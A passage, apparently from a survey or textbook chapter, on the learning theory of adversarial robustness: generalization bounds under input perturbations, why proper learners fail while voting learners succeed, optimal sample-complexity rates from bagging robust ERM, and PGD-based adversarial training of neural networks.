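They also show that the complexity under attack is at least this amount divided by √2. The complexity therefore depends on the number of coordinates whenever 1/p + 1/q is below 1, and no better proof can remove this dependence.

With r = 0.1, W = 1 and m = 10,000, the extra term for a maximum-norm attack on 784 pixels is 0.1 × 28/200 = 0.014 if W limits the Euclidean norm of the weights. This adds 0.28 to the risk bound at γ = 0.1. If W limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, the factor of 28 disappears and the attack adds only 0.01 to the bound. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) had already found this advantage of the second limit for maximum-norm attacks. But the second limit allows far fewer classifiers, and the best of them may have a higher margin loss on the sample.

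Neural networks have no such simple formula for the worst perturbation. The 2018 work replaces a network's robust loss with an upper bound that is easier to compute. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) transforms the network into a function whose ordinary risk can be used in place of the network's robust risk. If the replacement is much more pessimistic than the true robust loss, the resulting bound is valid but useless. Awasthi and colleagues instead bound the complexity of the network itself, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

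Real networks are usually too large for any of these bounds to be useful. A bound above 1 is vacuous, because no risk can exceed 1. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a first layer of 72 units makes the ordinary VC bound vacuous, because that layer has 72 × 784 = 56,448 weights. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, report that earlier bounds on robust risk, including those based on Rademacher complexity, also exceed 1 for modern networks. A vacuous bound gives no information about the size of the gap between training and test performance, which is often large for networks trained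 against attacks.

### Averaging over classifiers

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single classifier with a probability distribution Q over classifiers. Before seeing the sample, the learner fixes a distribution P, the prior. After training, it may choose any Q, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average risk under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)) / (2m) ).

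KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero if Q = P and grows as Q concentrates on classifiers that were unlikely under P. The bound therefore grows with how far training moves Q from P, not with the size of the whole class.

Suppose P is uniform over 1,000 hypotheses, m = 2,442 and δ = 0.01. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and the square root is 0.063, slightly worse than the 0.05 from the union bound. If Q spreads its weight evenly over half of the hypotheses, the divergence is ln 2 and the square root falls to 0.052.

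The bound also holds for the robust loss. It then limits the average of the individual classifiers' robust risks, so it covers an attacker who sees which classifier the defender has drawn from Q.

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, average over perturbations as well. Their classifier is a weighted majority vote of decision trees, and each example has its own distribution of perturbations. One of their risks is the probability that a single random perturbation fools the vote, and another is the probability that at least one of 100 does. Neither can exceed the robust risk, so an upper bound on either need not be an upper bound on the robust risk.

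In the experiments, the perturbations came from an attack on the prior vote, plus a little random noise. This attack did not use the final weights, which makes it similar to the fixed attacks that ordinary bounds cover. When telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with perturbations of Euclidean length about 1, a vote trained on attacked images had a measured single-perturbation risk of 2.1% and a bound of 6.5%. For 100 perturbations, the risk was 2.5% and the bound 14.3%. A PGD attack on the final vote succeeded on 2.8% of the test images, more than either averaged risk. Without rounding each tree's output to −1 or +1, the 14.3% bound rose to 139%.

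Mustafa and colleagues bound the average robust risk itself. Their bounds, obtained for convolutional networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, are the first below 1 for neural networks under attack. Two sources of randomness make these bounds possible. The weights follow a normal distribution around their trained values, and randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and takes the most common answer. The training error counts an example as correct only if the smoothed answer is right and common enough to rule out any successful attack within the permitted Euclidean distance. If that distance equals the standard deviation of the noise, the right answer must occur on at least 84% of noisy copies. The bound covers every permitted perturbation because this test does.

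The guarantee covers only Euclidean attacks, and it applies to an average over random networks, not to one network with fixed weights. Mustafa and colleagues also show that weight noise alone can increase a linear classifier's expected loss under attack, which is why they need the smoothing. Estimating the training error requires running many sampled networks on many noisy copies of every training image.

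PAC-Bayes can also bound the risk of a single fixed network. The proof adds random noise to the network's weights and requires that, at least half the time, the noise changes no output by more than γ/4. A network that tolerates a lot of noise can have a wide Q close to P, and so a small divergence. For inputs of length at most B, the resulting bounds grow with B times the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector). In the version for graph networks, an attack of size r only changes B to B + r. But if each of ten layers can double the length of a vector, the product is 1,024, and offsetting it takes about a million times as many examples. Training also cannot reduce the attack size r, and *S2O* (2026), a method for training networks against attacks, works on the statistics of the weights instead.

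Two papers from 2026 tighten these bounds. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers unattacked inputs and allows larger noise in directions of weight space that barely affect the output. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that classify graphs when an attacker can rewire the graph and change each node's features by a limited amount. Its bound replaces a factor that depends on the width of the hidden layers with the number of classes, which is often far smaller. The bound still contains spectral norms and an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a numerical guarantee for any particular network.

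### A bound from a count on the training set

A guarantee for only the trained predictor does not require uniform convergence. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the risk of one predictor from above and below, using only its training data. Its main case is support vector regression, which predicts a number by giving a band of fixed width around a line or curve. A prediction is wrong if the true value lies outside the band. Under attack, it is wrong if any permitted alteration of the example falls outside the band.

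Training balances a narrow band against penalties for examples that fall outside it. To make the band robust, the learner can also include a few altered versions of each example. The adversarial complexity s is the number of training examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

- some permitted alteration takes the example outside the trained band;
- one of the versions used in training lies exactly on the edge of the band.

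The first condition counts errors under attack on the training set. The second corrects for overfitting, because the examples on the edge help determine where the band lies. Removing an example that meets neither condition would leave the band unchanged, so such an example is much like a fresh one on which the attack fails.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

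low(s) ≤ risk under the worst permitted alteration ≤ high(s).

Both functions depend only on s, m and δ, and both approach s/m as m grows. Campi and colleagues define them through the roots of a polynomial equation, which a computer solves quickly. The theorem requires independent examples, and the number to be predicted must have a probability density for any given input, so that examples don't pile up on the edge of the band. The data distribution is otherwise unrestricted. The versions used in training must also be among the permitted alterations. If some are not, they are still counted whenever they fall outside the band, and only the upper bound holds.

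The attack used for the count can differ from the one used in training. The same band can be tested against larger and larger alterations, but each additional test adds another δ to the allowed probability that at least one of the results fails. Checking the first condition over an entire region of alterations is the hard part. Standard software can do this for straight bands, where the problem is convex, but it can be difficult for curved ones.

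Campi and colleagues tested the method on flight data from NASA, recorded as a small remotely piloted aircraft approached a stall. They predicted the lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wings produce, from two angles of the aircraft. They trained on 1,350 points from 12 flights, with δ = 0.0001. The "attack" was the natural variation between flights, which they modeled as an ellipsoid around each point.

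| Training | Relative width of band | Complexity s | Bounds on risk under attack | Estimate from four other flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points only | 1 | 108 | 4.8% to 12.0% | 7.6% |
| With 15 altered versions of each point | 1.18 | 14 | 0.20% to 2.93% | 1.36% |

Widening the band by 18% thus reduced the upper bound to about a quarter. Both estimates fall within the bounds, but they are only a rough check. Campi and colleagues could not observe every alteration of a point, so they multiplied the error rate on the other four flights by four, as if each point had one counterpart in each flight. This can count the same failure more than once, and it misses alterations that none of the flights contained.

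The theorem extends to other methods that train by minimising a convex function with penalties for violated constraints. Classification is harder to cover because labels take only a few values, which makes it more difficult to guarantee that examples have zero probability of lying exactly on the edge. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is also a non-convex problem. Campi and colleagues expect recent results for non-convex problems to resolve this second difficulty, but they do not prove it.

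## Why picking one classifier from the class can fail, and how voting repairs it

Without an attacker, a learner can learn any class of finite VC dimension by picking one of its members, but under attack this can fail. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation map (the rule that assigns each x its set U(x)) for which every proper learner, including robust ERM, fails however many examples it receives, even though some member of the class always has zero robust risk. The paper also proves that an improper learner, which may output a majority vote of several members, can learn every class of finite VC dimension under every perturbation map.

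### A class that defeats every proper learner

Fix a sample size m and take 3m inputs, called centres, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every centre has the label 1. Each hypothesis has m centres as its weak spots. The perturbation set of each weak spot contains one private point, shared with no other hypothesis, where the hypothesis outputs 0. It outputs 1 everywhere else, so an attacker can fool it at its weak spots and at no other centre.

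The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two points can receive all four labelings. Every hypothesis gives the same label to two private points of the same hypothesis, and no hypothesis outputs 0 on private points of two different hypotheses.

Let the data be uniform over 2m of the centres. The hypothesis whose weak spots are the other m centres has zero robust risk, but the training sample doesn't fully identify those centres. With m = 1,000, the sample covers about 787 of the 2,000 centres in use. Robust ERM finds a hypothesis with no weak spots among those 787, so its robust training error is zero. That hypothesis's 1,000 weak spots must then be among the 2,213 centres outside the sample. Of these, 1,213 are in use, but the sample gives no way to tell which. On average over the possible choices of the 2,000 centres, about 548 weak spots are at centres in use, which gives a robust risk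 of about 27%. No other proper learner does better on average, because every hypothesis in the class has 1,000 weak spots. Montasser and colleagues show that, for any m, some choice of centres gives the learner a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A learner with far more than m examples would see nearly all the centres in use and could choose a hypothesis that does not err at them. The full class therefore contains one such construction for each m, on separate centres, so that no sample size is enough. The hypotheses of each construction err at the centres of all the others. The VC dimension is still at most 1.

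A majority vote of any three hypotheses from the same construction has zero robust risk, even if each has a robust risk of 27%. No two hypotheses share a private point, so one altered input fools at most one of them, and the attacker would have to fool two to change the vote. The vote therefore outputs 1 on all the perturbation sets in use. It is deterministic, and the result holds even if the attacker knows all three hypotheses. A proper learner can't output this vote, because no hypothesis in the class outputs 1 on all those sets.

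### The boosting learner of 2019

In other classes, one altered input may fool many hypotheses, so the learner must choose the voters carefully. The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the largest number of hypotheses that can give every possible pattern of answers as the input varies. For thresholds d* = 1, because no input gets a 1 from the higher of two thresholds and a 0 from the lower. For linear classifiers d* is about the same as d, but for some classes it reaches its maximum of 2^(d+1) − 1.

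The 2019 learner uses boosting, which adds voters one at a time, each chosen to correct the errors of those before it.

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is a constant multiple of d, and keep all the resulting hypotheses.
2. List all altered versions of all training examples, with their labels. There may be infinitely many, but two versions with the same label can share one entry if every kept hypothesis gives them the same answer. Sauer's lemma, applied with inputs and hypotheses exchanged, shows that the shortened list is finite.
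3. Give each entry a weight. Some kept hypothesis errs on less than a third of the total weight. Add it to the vote, shift weight towards the entries it gets wrong, and repeat until at least 5/9 of the voters are right on every entry.
4. Keep a random selection of voters, whose number is a constant multiple of d*. With a suitable selection, the share of correct votes falls by less than 1/18 on every entry, so it stays above one half.

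Step 3 always finds a suitable hypothesis because of the ordinary VC bounds. If the learner draws n entries at random according to their weights, then with positive probability every hypothesis that fits them errs on less than a third of the total weight. Robust ERM, run on the original examples behind such a draw, fits all their altered versions, including the drawn entries, so it returns one of these hypotheses.

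The final vote has zero robust training error. That alone proves little, since robust ERM also had zero robust training error in the construction above. But the vote depends on only k of the m training examples, where k is of order d·d*. If a fixed procedure can rebuild a classifier from k training examples, and that classifier makes no errors under attack on the whole sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most

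(k·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples in order, and each choice gives a classifier that does not depend on the other m − k examples. A union bound over the choices gives the formula. For k = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.9%.

In the realizable setting, this argument leads to a sample size of order

(d·d*·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

In the agnostic setting, the learner first finds the largest subset of the sample that some hypothesis classifies correctly under attack, then applies boosting to that subset. The required sample size grows with 1/ε², with further logarithmic factors.

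These bounds settled whether classes of finite VC dimension are learnable, but not how many examples are needed to learn them. With d = 10, d* can be 2,047, so d·d* can be 20,470. The only general lower bound for a worst-case perturbation map was the ordinary one, of order d/ε. The learner also runs robust ERM about m^d times, which makes it far too slow to use. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a new learner or a new analysis could remove the exponential dependence on d, and suggested studying bagging.

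### Voters trained on resampled data

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many resampled copies of the data and combines the results by vote. In August 2026 Montasser proved that, in the realizable setting, bagging robust ERM is enough to learn robustly with a sample size linear in d. For each voter, the algorithm picks a random whole number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs robust ERM on them. With a number of voters of order d* + log(1/δ), the majority vote has a robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. The quantity d* affects only the number of voters.

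The proof turns the attack on the vote into a fixed attack, one that does not depend on the trained classifier. Write ĥ_S for the hypothesis that robust ERM returns on the sample S. For each example (x, y), take the altered input z in U(x) that ĥ_S misclassifies for the largest share of samples S. (If no z attains the largest share, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) This z depends on D and on the training method, but not on any particular sample, so always submitting it is a fixed attack and the ordinary VC bounds apply. Robust ERM also makes no training errors under this attack, because it fits every altered version of its training examples. Its risk under the attack is therefore small once m is large compared with d. In other words,

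E over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over S { ĥ_S(z) ≠ y } ]

is small. If the maximum moves inside the average over S, the attacker can choose a different z for each hypothesis. The expression then becomes the expected robust risk of a single robust ERM hypothesis, which in the earlier construction stayed at about 27%.

Montasser shows that the square of the largest share averages at most c·d/m for some constant c. By Markov's inequality, the share reaches one half on at most a 4c·d/m fraction of examples. These are the only examples on which an attacker could defeat a vote over all possible samples. The real voters come from resampling a single sample, so the rest of the proof applies the same bound to the uniform distribution over the sample and leaves out one example at a time.

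### At most 60d errors

In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof of the same realizable rate that relies mainly on counting. Their learner, which they call binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs robust ERM on the examples kept. The exact version runs robust ERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

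Suppose some hypothesis in H makes no errors under attack on a sample of m examples. For each example i, we build the vote from the other m − 1 examples and check whether an attacker can defeat it on example i. Let q be the number of examples on which the attacker succeeds. The claim is that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

For each of these q examples, we fix one altered input z_i in U(x_i) that the vote gets wrong and call it the witness for that error. The first step shows that many subsets lead to many errors on the witnesses.

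- The vote built without example i has one voter for each subset that omits i. These make up half of all 2^m subsets. The vote is wrong on z_i, so at least half of its voters are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all subsets.
- Averaged over all subsets, robust ERM therefore gets at least q/4 of the q witnesses wrong.
- Let g be the share of subsets that get at least q/5 witnesses wrong. No subset gets more than q wrong, so q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5. This gives g ≥ 1/16.

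The second step shows that no single pattern of errors can occur for many subsets.

- By Sauer's lemma, the hypotheses in H produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on the q witnesses, provided that q is at least d.
- At least 1/16 of subsets get q/5 or more witnesses wrong, so some pattern with that many errors comes from at least a 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) share of all subsets.
- If a subset contains example i, robust ERM is right on all of U(x_i), including z_i. A subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit every example whose witness the pattern gets wrong. That means omitting at least q/5 specific examples, which only a 2^(−q/5) share of subsets do.

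Together, the two steps give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is 16 × 163.1^d. The left side is already larger when d = 1 (4,096 against about 2,610), and the gap widens as d or q increases, so q is at most 60d.

The argument does not depend on the size of U(x). Bounds that hold for the whole class at once had to allow a different fooling input for each hypothesis on each example, so the number of loss patterns could become very large. To defeat a vote, a single input must fool at least half of the voters, so the proof can use the same input for all voters on a given example. It then only has to count ordinary label patterns on q fixed inputs, and d limits the number of those patterns.

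By the symmetry argument from ordinary learning, the count also bounds the expected robust risk, which is at most 60d/(m + 1) with m training examples. The argument works here because the vote is complete before the attacker acts and the robust loss already accounts for the attacker's choice, so only the original examples need to be interchangeable. It failed earlier for a learner that built its prediction around the altered input. With d = 10, about 12,000 examples bring the expected robust risk to at most 0.05.

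### From the average to nearly every sample

Even when the expected risk is small, some training samples can produce bad classifiers. For a failure probability of δ = 0.01, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the risk is at most 100 times its expected value. Hanneke and Shaeiri get a much better bound with a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2023 for ordinary learning. Montasser uses the same technique.

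For each t from m/4 to m − 1, we build a vote f_t from the first t examples and test it under attack on example t + 1. In the original order, f_t is built before example t + 1 is seen, so its loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of its robust risk. In reverse order, suppose we know which t + 1 examples came first but not their order. Each is then equally likely to be the test example, so the expected loss is at most 60d/(t + 1). Summing this bound over all the tests gives about 83d, regardless of m.

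Concentration inequalities for such sequences show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the votes f_t is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m. The bound now contains the term log(1/δ), which is about 4.6 for δ = 0.01, instead of the factor 1/δ, which is 100.

The learner still has to output a single classifier, so it takes a majority vote of all the f_t. If an attacker fools this vote with some z, then z fools at least half of the f_t. The robust loss of the vote is therefore at most twice the average robust loss of the f_t.

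### When no hypothesis is perfect

In the agnostic setting, robust ERM may err even on examples it was trained on, and a fixed cut-off at half the votes is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep the share of voters that output 1. They average this share over votes trained on the first t examples, with t ranging from about a third to two thirds of the sample, and use the last third to choose the cut-off with the fewest errors under attack.

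The analysis compares the examples that a subset keeps with those it omits. On the kept examples, the subset's hypothesis makes no more errors under attack than the best hypothesis for the whole sample does. On the omitted ones, the average number of errors on the witnesses can be higher by at most order √(dm), because a class of VC dimension d can't match the random choice of omitted examples any more closely. Ignoring the first α of each loss, for a small α, replaces √(dm) with d/α, which does not grow with the sample size, and the learner does not need α as an input.

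Let R* be the lowest robust risk in the class, or the value it approaches. The main theorem says that, for every perturbation map and every distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust risk ≤ R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ),

where C is a constant. The sample size is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. If R* is small but not zero, the number lies in between. When the square-root term dominates, a class with R* = 0.04 needs about a twenty-fifth of the examples that the bound requires for R* close to 1.

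| Learner | Realizable sample size | Agnostic sample size | Runs of robust ERM (realizable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, Montasser and colleagues | (d·d*·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | d·d*/ε², with logarithmic factors | about m^d |
| Bagging, Montasser | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d/ε², with logarithmic factors | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Binomial bagging, Hanneke and Shaeiri | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | exponential in m, or m·(d* + log(m/δ)) with sampled subsets |

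All entries omit constant factors. No learner can improve on the last row's sample sizes by more than a constant factor, because the perturbation map could be U(x) = {x}, where the ordinary lower bounds apply. So in the worst case over distributions, an attack increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

For a particular distribution, robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for certain pairs of normally distributed classes in n dimensions, a constant number of examples is enough without an attack, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/log n. This is consistent with the new theorem, which allows a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, and that is n + 1 for linear classifiers.

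Hanneke and Shaeiri report that their main technical ideas came from an extensive exchange with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Montasser also reports using AI models to develop several ideas and proofs.

### How many voters the learner needs

Without an attacker, a vote of three ERM hypotheses achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proves that under attack, so few voters are not enough in general. For every d and every sample size m, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 with the following property. For any learner limited to d* − 1 runs of robust ERM, there is a class in the family and a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. With d = 10, 2,046 runs can fail at any sample size.

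For example, when d = 1, d* = 3, so the learner gets two runs. Suppose they return h₁ and h₂. There is an input u on which h₁ outputs 0 and all other hypotheses output 1, and an input v on which h₂ outputs 1 and all others output 0. Neither h₁ nor h₂ distinguishes u from v, since h₁ outputs 0 on both and h₂ outputs 1 on both. The hypothesis with zero robust risk is almost certainly one the learner has not seen, so it outputs 1 on u and 0 on v.

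The class contains many scrambled copies of this pattern, and the learner cannot tell which input has which role in a copy that its training examples didn't cover. Whatever it outputs on the two inputs, the attacker succeeds about half the time by submitting u when the label is 1 and v when the label is 0. A third returned hypothesis would distinguish any such pair. More data does not help, because the construction uses more hypotheses and more copies as m grows.

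The theorem applies to learners that access the class only through the outputs of robust ERM, so it does not rule out a faster method for learners that can use the full definition of a class. For linear classifiers, where d* is about d, the required number of voters is modest.

### When a single classifier is enough

Some classes contain a good substitute for the vote. For example, a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, at their median. Hanneke and Shaeiri extend this idea with the projection number, the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses, some member of the class matches their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the hypotheses differ from that vote. For thresholds, k = 2.

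If k is finite, a proper learner can replace each vote by such a member. An attacker who fools this member on an example must use an input that at least a 1/k share of the voters get wrong. The same counting argument then works with 1/k in place of one half, and the sample size is of order

(k·d·log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

in the realizable setting. This also improves the best earlier bound for ordinary proper learning, which grew with k². For the class that defeats every proper learner, k is infinite. A large vote from one of its constructions has at most one dissenter on any altered input, yet every single hypothesis has private points where it is wrong.

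### Earlier bounds that the new rates replace

Before 2026, one way to get a sample size nearly linear in d was to relax the goal. In tolerant learning, which Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner introduced, the attacker can move an input by at most r, but the learner only has to compete with the best hypothesis against a stronger attacker, who can move it by (1 + γ)r. The best earlier bound for inputs with p coordinates was of order

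(d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

up to logarithmic factors. For small colour photographs with p = 3,072 and a tolerance of γ = 0.1, the factor multiplying d is more than 7,000. The new rate has no such factor and needs no tolerance. Tolerance does not rescue proper learning in general either, since Ashtiani and colleagues found that fully proper tolerant learning can be impossible even for classes of VC dimension 1. Under extra geometric conditions, however, a tolerant variant of robust ERM does work.

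Voting also improves the bound for perturbation sets with at most k members by removing a factor of log k. Robust ERM needs on the order of d·log k examples, ignoring ε and δ, and log k is about 2,221 for the 17^784 altered versions of a small image. A proper learner cannot always avoid this factor. In the construction with private points, each perturbation set must hold a separate private point for every hypothesis that is weak at its centre, so k is exponential in m. A proper learner still fails there with m examples, which is on the order of log k.

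The new theorem also helps learners that don't know the perturbation sets and must query a perfect attack oracle. Montasser shows that the number of queries falls from exponential in d and d* to a polynomial in d and d* times the class's online mistake bound.

### The best rate for a particular attacker

The optimal rates describe the hardest perturbation map for a given d. Some maps make the problem far easier, even for a class of infinite VC dimension. Suppose H contains every possible function and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Any classifier that isn't constant then has a robust risk of 1, so the learner only has to compete with the two constant functions. In the realizable setting, one example shows which of them is right.

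*Adversarially Robust Learning* gives a learner that is close to optimal for every class and every perturbation map. The learner uses a graph whose nodes are all the data sets of n examples that some hypothesis in H labels correctly under attack. An edge connects two data sets if they differ in just one example and the two differing examples have opposite labels and perturbation sets that share some input z. A learner that has seen the n − 1 shared examples and then receives z has no way to distinguish which of the two examples z came from, so it must err on one of them.

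The learner resolves all these conflicts in advance by pointing each line towards the data set whose label it will output. If, for every data set, the conflicts resolved against it involve at most s of its n examples, the expected robust risk is at most s/n. In the realizable setting, with the best choice of directions and 2n − 1 training examples, the learner's worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times what any other learner achieves with n examples.

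The same graph yields a dimension that determines learnability. It is the largest n for which, in some finite part of the graph, every way of directing the lines makes some data set lose conflicts over at least n/3 of its examples. A class is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite, and the realizable sample complexity is then the dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. The 2022 paper conjectured that the lines can always be directed so that no data set loses conflicts over more than a constant multiple of d examples. Montasser's leave-one-out bound proves this conjecture.

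Another conjecture from 2022 is still open. It concerns a simpler dimension, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph exists where every data set has a conflict over each of its examples. Without an attack, this dimension equals the VC dimension. If the conjecture is true, this dimension also gives the right sample complexity for each pair of class and perturbation map, apart from factors that depend on ε and δ.

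Voting over robust ERMs cannot be the best method for every such pair. It uses only the perturbation sets of the training examples, and *Adversarially Robust Learning* shows that this can make learning fail when the VC dimension is infinite. In its example, the inputs come in pairs, one labeled 1 and the other 0, with a third input z between them that the attacker can reach from only one of the two. A learner given the whole perturbation map can assign z the label of that input without any training data. If it is given only the perturbation sets of its training examples, it has to guess on every pair it hasn't seen, and for any sample size, some arrangement gives it an expected robust risk of at least 1/6.

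### The cost of computing the vote

The new theorems treat robust ERM as a single operation, but running it may be hard because it requires finding a hypothesis that is right on whole perturbation sets. If robust ERM is efficient for some class and d* is moderate, Montasser's learner is efficient too. Its voters are independent, so they can be trained in parallel, whereas boosting has to train its voters in sequence.

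A learner may have only an ordinary training method that ignores attacks. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show how to build a robust learner from any such method. The robust learner must run the method more times as the number of altered versions per example increases. They prove that this growth, which is logarithmic, is unavoidable. The number of altered versions can therefore still affect the amount of computation, even though it no longer affects how many examples a learner needs.

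Adversarial training of neural networks only approximates robust ERM, so the theorems do not cover the networks it produces. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote over such networks would be more robust on new examples.

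## How neural networks are trained against attacks, and how far they fall short

Adversarial training is the usual way to approximate robust ERM for neural networks. It uses an attack to alter the training examples as the network learns, and trains the network on the altered versions. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the form that most later work builds on.

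### Training on the output of an attack

Write θ for the network's weights and L(θ, z, y) for its loss on input z with label y. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that minimise

E over (x, y) from D of [ max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

In practice, the average over the training sample replaces the expectation. Minimizing this average with the 0–1 loss would be robust ERM. But networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, and a small adjustment almost never changes the 0–1 loss, so the loss doesn't indicate which adjustments would help. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to every label, and the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%.

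Training repeats the following steps on one small batch of examples after another.

1. Start from a random point in each example's perturbation set.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and move every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction. If a pixel has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value. Repeat this several times.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on them.

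The second step is the PGD attack, which in symbols replaces z with

clip( z + α·sign(∇L) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 out of 255 and took 7 steps of size 2. Later work commonly takes ten steps, which makes a training iteration nine times as expensive as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

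The third step adjusts the weights as if the worst altered image were fixed, but that image changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that the adjustment still reduces the maximum loss if the loss is continuously differentiable and z is an exact maximiser. Neither condition holds here. Most networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the loss has kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily.

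### Where the method departs from robust ERM

PGD can miss the worst perturbation. To see how often this might matter, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it can't rule out rare points with a far higher loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient search can be exact for every network unless P equals NP.

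Training can fail completely if the search is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack with large perturbations, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against PGD. Even a good search gives only a lower limit on the robust training loss, whereas the bounds for whole classes need the true value. *S2O*, for example, distinguishes the perturbation that an attack returns from the worst possible one, and states its bound in terms of the latter.

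Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by charging the attacker for moving an input instead of setting a hard limit. The attacker maximises

L(θ, z, y) − γ·c(z, x),

where c(z, x) is the cost of moving x to z, such as the squared distance, and γ is the price. If the network is smooth and γ is high enough, this function has a single peak, which gradient steps find reliably. Write φ for its maximum. Any attack whose average cost is at most b then causes an expected loss of at most γb plus the average of φ. The guarantee is real but modest. It needs smooth units in place of ReLUs, a high price makes the bound loose for all but small perturbations, and it covers the surrogate loss.

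Minimising the surrogate loss can also select the classifier that makes more errors. Suppose there are ten attacked examples with two possible labels. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 90% on nine of them and 0.1% on the tenth, while network B gives it 60% on seven and 40% on three. A makes one error and B makes three, but the average cross-entropy is 0.79 for A and 0.63 for B, so minimising it selects B.

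With more than two labels, an attacker who maximises the surrogate loss can also miss an image that would fool the network. Suppose there are ten labels and two permitted altered images. On the first, the network gives the correct label a probability of 30% and spreads the rest evenly, so its answer is right and its cross-entropy loss is 1.20. On the second, it gives the correct label 45% and a wrong one 50%, so its answer is wrong but its loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy submits the first image and fails. One chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* therefore recasts adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and defender pursue different objectives.

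Finally, adversarial training returns one network rather than a vote among several predictors. Every proper learner fails on the 2019 class, and Montasser points out that this includes any method that picks a member of the class by minimising a surrogate loss. Nobody has shown that real networks fail for the same reason, but they too have a low loss on attacked training examples and a high loss on new examples.

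### Robust on the training images, fragile on new ones

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared accuracy under attack on training and test images. Its CIFAR-10 network classified almost all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% under attack with only a small gap. So on CIFAR-10, training had largely succeeded in finding weights that withstood PGD on the training images, but much of this robustness did not carry over to new images.

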